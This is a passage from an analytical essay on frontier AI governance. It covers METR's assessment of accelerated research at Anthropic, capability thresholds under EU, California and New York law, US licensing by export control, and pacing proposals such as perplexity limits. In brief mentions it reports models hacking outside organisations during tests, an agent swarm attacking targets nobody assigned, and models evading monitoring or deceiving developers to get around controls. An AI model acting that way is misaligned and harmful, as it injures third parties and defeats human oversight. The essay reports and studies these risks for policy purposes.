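Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automated it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that Anthropic's case rested substantially on evidence the public could not see, including the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

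METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. It had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. The second reason is fairly weak as a warning system, because such reports would appear only after the model had automated the research. METR seems to have recognised the general problem, since it asked Anthropic to publish more leading indicators, which are measurements that change before the thing they are meant to predict.

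Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered models up to 15 July, a week after the company revised the threshold. It still rated the risk from automated research as low. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company was less sure of this than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company put into use. Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

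Anthropic was less sure in the unpublished version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

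In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". METR was right about this. In the policy's example, a speed-up of 1.97 means growth of about 76-fold a year, and the threshold is 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell the two apart.

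The burden of proof also mattered. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was well below a threshold, which an estimate of just under two would hardly have done. The 2026 rule is met only if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling, so the same estimate let the company report that it had not yet reached the threshold.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's review was part of a larger investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR did not request or get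 direct access to the unreleased models.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The limit to well-specified tasks is important because a task that a computer can grade is easier to improve on than one where people disagree about what a good answer is. News coverage often left out this qualification. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

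The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
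| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row comes mostly from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration is not real. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

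METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One staff member thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more of them. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

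METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets.

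The reason given for the redactions is probably true. If the hazard is that AI research accelerates, then an explanation of how one company accelerated its research is itself somewhat hazardous. But the company would want to hide that explanation from its competitors anyway, so an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Meanwhile, Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, under the name "closing the loop", the core of the business plan. Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it did not achieve self-improvement. It was also unwilling to slow down alone, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down together.

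An amended version followed on 2 November. It stated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold for research acceleration (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR published its two assessments three days later. In a second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had decided the threshold was met. The company explained that it had reached this decision by looking at its "overall rate of progress" and at how capable it expected later models to be. Its observations of existing models were not the basis.

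One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. But the policy's wording made them harder to reconcile than necessary. A threshold for acceleration applies to a company's progress over a year or more, so it makes limited sense to ask whether one model has crossed it.

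A share prospectus is a strange place to learn about a safety threshold, but it may have made the disclosure more reliable. Investors can sue a company that leaves something important out of a prospectus, whereas Anthropic can amend its safety policy whenever its board agrees. The incentives are still mixed, because investors may see accelerating research as a warning or as a reason to buy.

### When was the line crossed?

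The day after METR's assessment came out, and four days before Anthropic's announcement, Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the investigation and had not seen the redacted evidence. METR had found only that a crossing by mid-July was plausible. Anthropic's answer was "not yet" in August, "imminently" at the start of November, and then yes, but not for the models it already had.

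The published numbers do not quite support Cotra if the rule is taken literally. METR's main figure is 1.9, and it compares the past year with an average period, whereas the policy calls for comparison with the fastest sustained one. Comparing progress with and without AI is stricter still. If progress is twice as fast as before and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then on the simplest accounting it would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7.

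But two good arguments support Cotra's reading. First, METR's evaluators based their figure of about two partly on evidence that outsiders cannot see, which they considered more informative than the index. Second, the policy's threshold depends on what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. A company whose pace has nearly doubled, and which sees no reason for the rise to stop, would usually expect it to reach double. Anthropic had already come close to saying so on 2 November with the phrase "may imminently meet". On balance, Anthropic could reasonably have declared the threshold met in August, and its eventual decision relied on the part of the rule that would have allowed it to do so.

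### Why use a forecast

Measurements of progress always come late. A company has to train and test a model before it can be scored, and it takes several more models to distinguish a new trend from one lucky release. Outsiders wait longer, because a company may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them, if it releases them at all. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been a single jump, and that the claimed acceleration appears clearly only when internal models are included. METR therefore dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic staff could use them.

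Averaging adds a delay of its own. Suppose the true pace of progress rises steadily from its normal rate to twice that rate over twelve months. At that point, the average over the past year is only 1.5 times normal. If the rise continues, the yearly average takes another six months to reach twice normal, and by then the true pace is two and a half times normal. A company that waited for the average to double would lose half a year while its other warning times were shrinking.

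Writing and checking the reports also takes time. The August report described models as of 15 July, and METR's review of it appeared on 5 November, 113 days after that date. At the recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, the time horizon of AI models on software tasks would have doubled over that period.

A forecast can remove most of this delay. Anthropic can see how well its unfinished models perform, how much of the work its AI tools have taken over and what its next training runs should achieve, so it may know that the doubling is coming well before the index shows it. Outsiders without this data have underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An estimate in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks before the METR report, was already at least 1.5.

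Outsiders cannot check a forecast by repeating a test, as a rival or a government could at least try to do if Anthropic reported that a score had passed a certain number. The evidence behind this forecast is also mostly secret, although METR did see Anthropic's predictions of a future model's results. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company for the rest of the evidence.

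The policy also does not specify how soon Anthropic must expect the rate of progress to double for the condition to be met. An employee who thought in 2024 that AI would eventually double the pace of research could have argued that the condition was already met, while a cautious forecaster could wait to conclude this until the doubling was a month away. When the condition is met therefore depends on how far ahead Anthropic chooses to look. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by naming a period, perhaps six months, and by giving METR a dated forecast of the next models' scores. METR could publish the forecast after the models were finished, so that everyone could see how accurate it was.

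How much the timing matters depends on whether acceleration causes further acceleration. Cotra calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Such extrapolations assume that nothing else slows progress, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments or a lack of good ideas. If they are even roughly right, a trigger that requires two or three quarters of data would fire too late to give much warning.

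### What the threshold requires

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this stage includes ambitious research into protecting model weights from the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of theft, misconduct by insiders and training that departs from the company's stated principles. It plans to study Claude's behaviour regularly, and aims for its internal testers to become better at getting around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.

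Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are far stricter. A developer at this stage should be able to argue strongly that its models will not make any user significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even one backed by a leading state. The same should hold for malicious insiders, including the chief executive. The developer should also assume that AI systems did much of the analysis behind its safety case and may have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

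The determination could in principle trigger Anthropic's promise to delay its work while it has a clear lead, since that promise also covers a highly capable model that is about to exist. But Anthropic would first need clear evidence that it has such a lead.

An outside review is the more likely consequence, though it is less certain than it should be. The rule requiring one for heavily redacted risk reports applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model in the report has crossed the threshold. In August there was no such model, and Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review. In November Anthropic declared the threshold met but excluded Mythos 5.2, so it could still argue that no existing model makes a review compulsory. However, the plan for this stage promises an outside reviewer for the risk reports even if Anthropic has not concluded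 that a model crossed the threshold. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

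## Laws that require plans for capabilities not yet reached

Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and no government had a say in either version. The European Union, California and New York have begun to turn such company policies into legal duties. Legislators in all three had to write rules about abilities that no model had yet shown, and they avoided naming the level at which an ability becomes too dangerous. Their laws use a simple number, mainly the amount of computation used to train a model, to determine which developers are covered, and require those developers to define the dangerous levels themselves and plan what to do about them.

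### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". *EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models and has a significant effect because of their reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

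Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months and the European Commission published in July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may follow the Code or show compliance with the Act in another way. The part on severe risks, available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits each signatory to writing a safety framework based on risk tiers.

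Measure 4.1 of the Code requires companies to define systemic risk tiers by what a model can do, to make them measurable, and to include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached". For example, if a company's best model can already help a novice make a known weapon, the company must also describe a more dangerous capability, specifically enough that a test could detect it.

Measure 1.1 also requires the company to outline the safeguards it would need on reaching each tier, and to estimate when it will have a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing ones. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made with other companies, but the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

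The forecast is the most useful of these requirements, because a regulator can compare it with the response time. Suppose a company expects to reach the next tier in 6 to 18 months, and the safeguards for that tier take 9 months to build. If the earliest date is right, safeguards started today would be ready three months late. The Code doesn't require this comparison, but Measure 4.2 comes close. Under it, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and it must act if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable. Its judgment must include a safety margin for tests that underestimate the model's abilities, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that people get around.

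The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, and it may revise its framework. But it must record its reasons and give each new version, unredacted, to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. A company that loosened a tier just before a release would therefore have to explain the change to the regulator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, slightly overstates the constraint when it argues that fixing the tiers beforehand at least prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance at that point.

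The AI Office's staff might not have time to study the forecasts. The experts who led the drafting warned in 2025 that the office had few staff, who were always facing urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit to do this, and a safety unit of 100 people.

### The first inquiries

Companies have had to comply with these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, order recalls, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

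The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said on 9 October that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of the inquiries, because their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

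The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Both companies' accidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code covers testing more clearly, because its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the lawyers' doubts are correct, the Commission may receive a company's forecast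 of a dangerous capability and still have no authority over the tests in which the capability first appears.

### California and New York

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has started training a general-purpose model using, or intending to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year.

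A catastrophic risk, under this law, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
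- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The word "foreseeable" lets the definition cover abilities that no model has shown. The law excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere.

California requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects. These include how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to recognise models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The law does not specify the thresholds, the size of the safety margin or when to stop.

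The state's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. This gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break. A company may rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

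New York's RAISE Act isn't yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

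The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and its wording on thresholds, except that companies must describe "in detail" how they handle their thresholds. Companies still set these thresholds themselves. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can add reporting requirements.

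| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
| Can officials stop a dangerous model? | Yes, by restriction or recall | No | No |
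| Highest fine | 3% of yearly sales | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Enforcement begins | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the European maximum is $300 million, or 300 times the Californian penalty for one violation.

Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most qualifying events involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Breaking into another company's database does not qualify by itself, so developers would probably not have had to report most of the break-ins of 2026.

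### OpenAI's framework for both sets of rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of a fuller one under the EU's Code. It describes three tiers for hacking, three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and three for loss of control.

In hacking and biology, the upper two tiers closely follow the High and Critical levels of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, even though OpenAI adopted a much stricter definition of severe harm. The older definition referred to thousands of deaths, while the new one, taken from California's law, starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law allows OpenAI to keep similar thresholds because it lets companies set their own.

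OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The best company policies also place the burden of proof on showing that a model hasn't crossed the threshold. The law doesn't require this, so another developer could wait for proof that a model has crossed it and still comply.

The Code requires tiers to be measurable, which is hard to achieve in the tiers for loss of control. A model in the highest tier would outperform the most expert humans on most complex projects, and would be so stealthy that monitoring could not reliably tell whether it was evading control. This stealth is hard to measure because a model that had it could also escape detection by the test. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

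It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and argues that monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing beforehand. This may be true of influence campaigns, whose effects depend on how people use a model. But the Code specifically requires tiers for four risks: manipulation, hacking, weapons and loss of control. The public summary therefore seems to fall short, though the fuller version that the AI Office receives may not.

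The summary also has no estimate of when OpenAI will reach the next tier, and it doesn't match particular safeguards to particular tiers. Ten weeks after publishing the summary, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had hacking ability at the Critical level, which corresponds to the highest tier. A public forecast would have shown whether the company expected this.

OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards. In the separate document it wrote for California, OpenAI states that if a model's risk is excessive, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. California's penalty for developers that break their own frameworks therefore probably doesn't cover the promise to halt, although the state's ban on misleading statements might.

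### Training compute as a stand-in

The laws use training compute to select developers because a company can calculate it before training begins. For most language models, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American limit. Outsiders can check roughly, too. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁶ in about 145 days.

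SB 53 makes these advantages explicit. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether other people can verify the answer. A test based on capabilities does badly on all three criteria.

Compute is only a rough measure of a model's ability. Early counts often focused on a model's long first training run, but much of its skill can come from later training. Both American laws therefore include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. They don't mention the computation a developer uses to generate training data with another, larger model, though this data can pass on some of the larger model's skill with relatively little computation.

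Efficiency gains are harder to handle. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the rate in Anthropic's worked example for its research threshold. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. In three years, a model with that ability could therefore fall outside both the European presumption and the American definition. Even a large frontier developer would not have to cover the model in its framework, because SB 53 applies the framework only to models above the compute limit.

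The training total also leaves out computing at run time. The Code partly addresses this by directing companies to take run-time computing into account and by listing it among the possible triggers for extra tests. The American definitions count only the computing used in training.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. More models pass the threshold as spending on training grows. If legislators raise it to exclude ordinary models, they will miss more of the small, efficient ones.

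These errors would matter more if passing the limit meant a ban. In all three places, a developer that passes it mostly has to write plans and publish or file documents, so a false alarm does fairly little harm. A miss is more serious, because a developer below the limit may never have to look for the dangerous ability. The American revenue test adds to this problem, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales can train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without having to write a framework.

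All three laws provide for updates, but at different speeds. The Commission can change the numerical threshold, explore thresholds based on capability, or make it easier for a company to contest the presumption. California's department must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's office will make its first recommendations in 2028. The European Code also calls for a review about every two years and, in very rare cases, emergency changes that take effect immediately.

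### Washington acts without a published trigger

The US federal government took a different approach. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI hacking ability, and then a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The review period was 30 days, down from 90 in a draft Trump had declined to sign, according to commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

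*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the order as ruling out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". An analysis in Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have required a licence anyway without a statute authorising it.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, and the models were unavailable until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection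 to this becoming "the long-term default".

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. The description seems fair, because a developer that has seen the government remove a rival's product will not regard a request to wait as voluntary.

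This licensing is odd, though, because applicants can't read the rules. According to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner lists basic matters that remain unclear, such as which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether a participating company can still share models with foreign governments.

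### Predictability against speed

The export-control order kept two models off the market for 19 days. It came nearly two months before the government reportedly finished its framework. No state law could have kept the models off the market, because neither California nor New York gave officials the power to block a model.

Legislation is slow compared with the growth of AI capabilities. The RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after Hochul signed it. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. The EU can withdraw a model, but about five months after OpenAI disclosed its break-in, the Commission was still reading replies.

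The federal government acted quickly partly by stretching an old law. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the country. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, this rule fits chatbots poorly, because the answers a foreign user might get do not exist yet and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. The department had also rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list in May 2025. A court might therefore reject the same measure in a later, more serious case.

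When a government acts without a stated threshold, its motives are also hard to judge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and raised the suspicion that the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude mattered more than any danger from the models. Outsiders can't easily test that suspicion because they have no agreed level of capability to compare the models against.

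Predictable rules also shorten the response time, because developers who know which ability will lead to restrictions can build the safeguards beforehand. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that case-by-case interventions without clear rules had created major uncertainty. The government could publish a description of the ability that leads to restrictions while keeping the questions in a hacking benchmark secret, since publishing the questions could help attackers and let developers train for the test.

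California makes thresholds public but lets each company choose its own. The federal government is developing a threshold but keeping it secret. A better law would have the government publish the threshold and allow a short emergency hold. For example, officials could delay a release for 30 days on reasonable suspicion, but would have to lift the delay unless they could show by then that the model might have crossed the published threshold. At 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons grow by about 21% in 30 days, so the hold would set a developer back relatively little if the suspicion proved wrong.

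## Proposals to limit AI progress by a measurable number

A government can publish a threshold only for an ability that somebody has thought of. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue for a broader rule, which they call pacing, that would hold back general progress until safeguards caught up, whatever the next danger turned out to be. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term for controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI systems above a specified level of capability.

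In late July, more than 1,200 employees of these companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signers accepted that no company could realistically slow down by itself.

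### What Anthropic will and won't do alone

Anthropic had already said in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that it expected it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It could pause alone immediately, but thought this would mostly change who was in the lead.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) openly called for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

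Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only the first by itself. In that step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like that of employees. This would let outsiders see how fast Anthropic is progressing but would not slow it down. The second step, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, would need the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries. It would also need government support, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third step would need agreement with authoritarian governments.

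*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. This is a fair point about alignment research but a weaker excuse for not having started work on verification, since Anthropic itself noted that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build.

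In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wanted limits even for a perfectly aligned system, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

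*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's suggestion to measure such limits by perplexity. The idea came from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published eight days earlier. In it, Pachocki asked developers to agree on a first limit and on what they would have to achieve before crossing it. They might, for example, have to develop a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and which he expected to become less reliable.

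### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model so that it gives more probability to the tokens that really do come next. To score the result, the developer takes *N* tokens of text that the model has never seen and records the probability *p* that it gave to each correct one. Then

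log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity).

Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss. If a model gives the four correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, its loss is about 1.15 and its perplexity about 3.2. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A better model might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, for a loss of 0.58 and a perplexity of 1.8. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

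OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has used its own internal code as the test text and kept that code out of training. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns follow from the formula.

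| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

Small differences in loss compound over a text. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about ten billion times as probable.

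### Why a rule-maker might want this number

Developers can measure perplexity without first imagining a specific danger. A test of whether a model can help with weapons, by contrast, needs questions about weapons, and models soon answer most of them. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. A developer can also calculate it early, before the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on training compute does not.

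In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores OpenAI published for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take roughly three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. OpenAI already had the model with a loss of 0.76 when Pachocki wrote.

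The cause of the acceleration is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fall should slow when the backlog runs out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test text is small. There have been too few models since February to settle whether the new rate will last, which a limit's designers would need to know to estimate their warning time.

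### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

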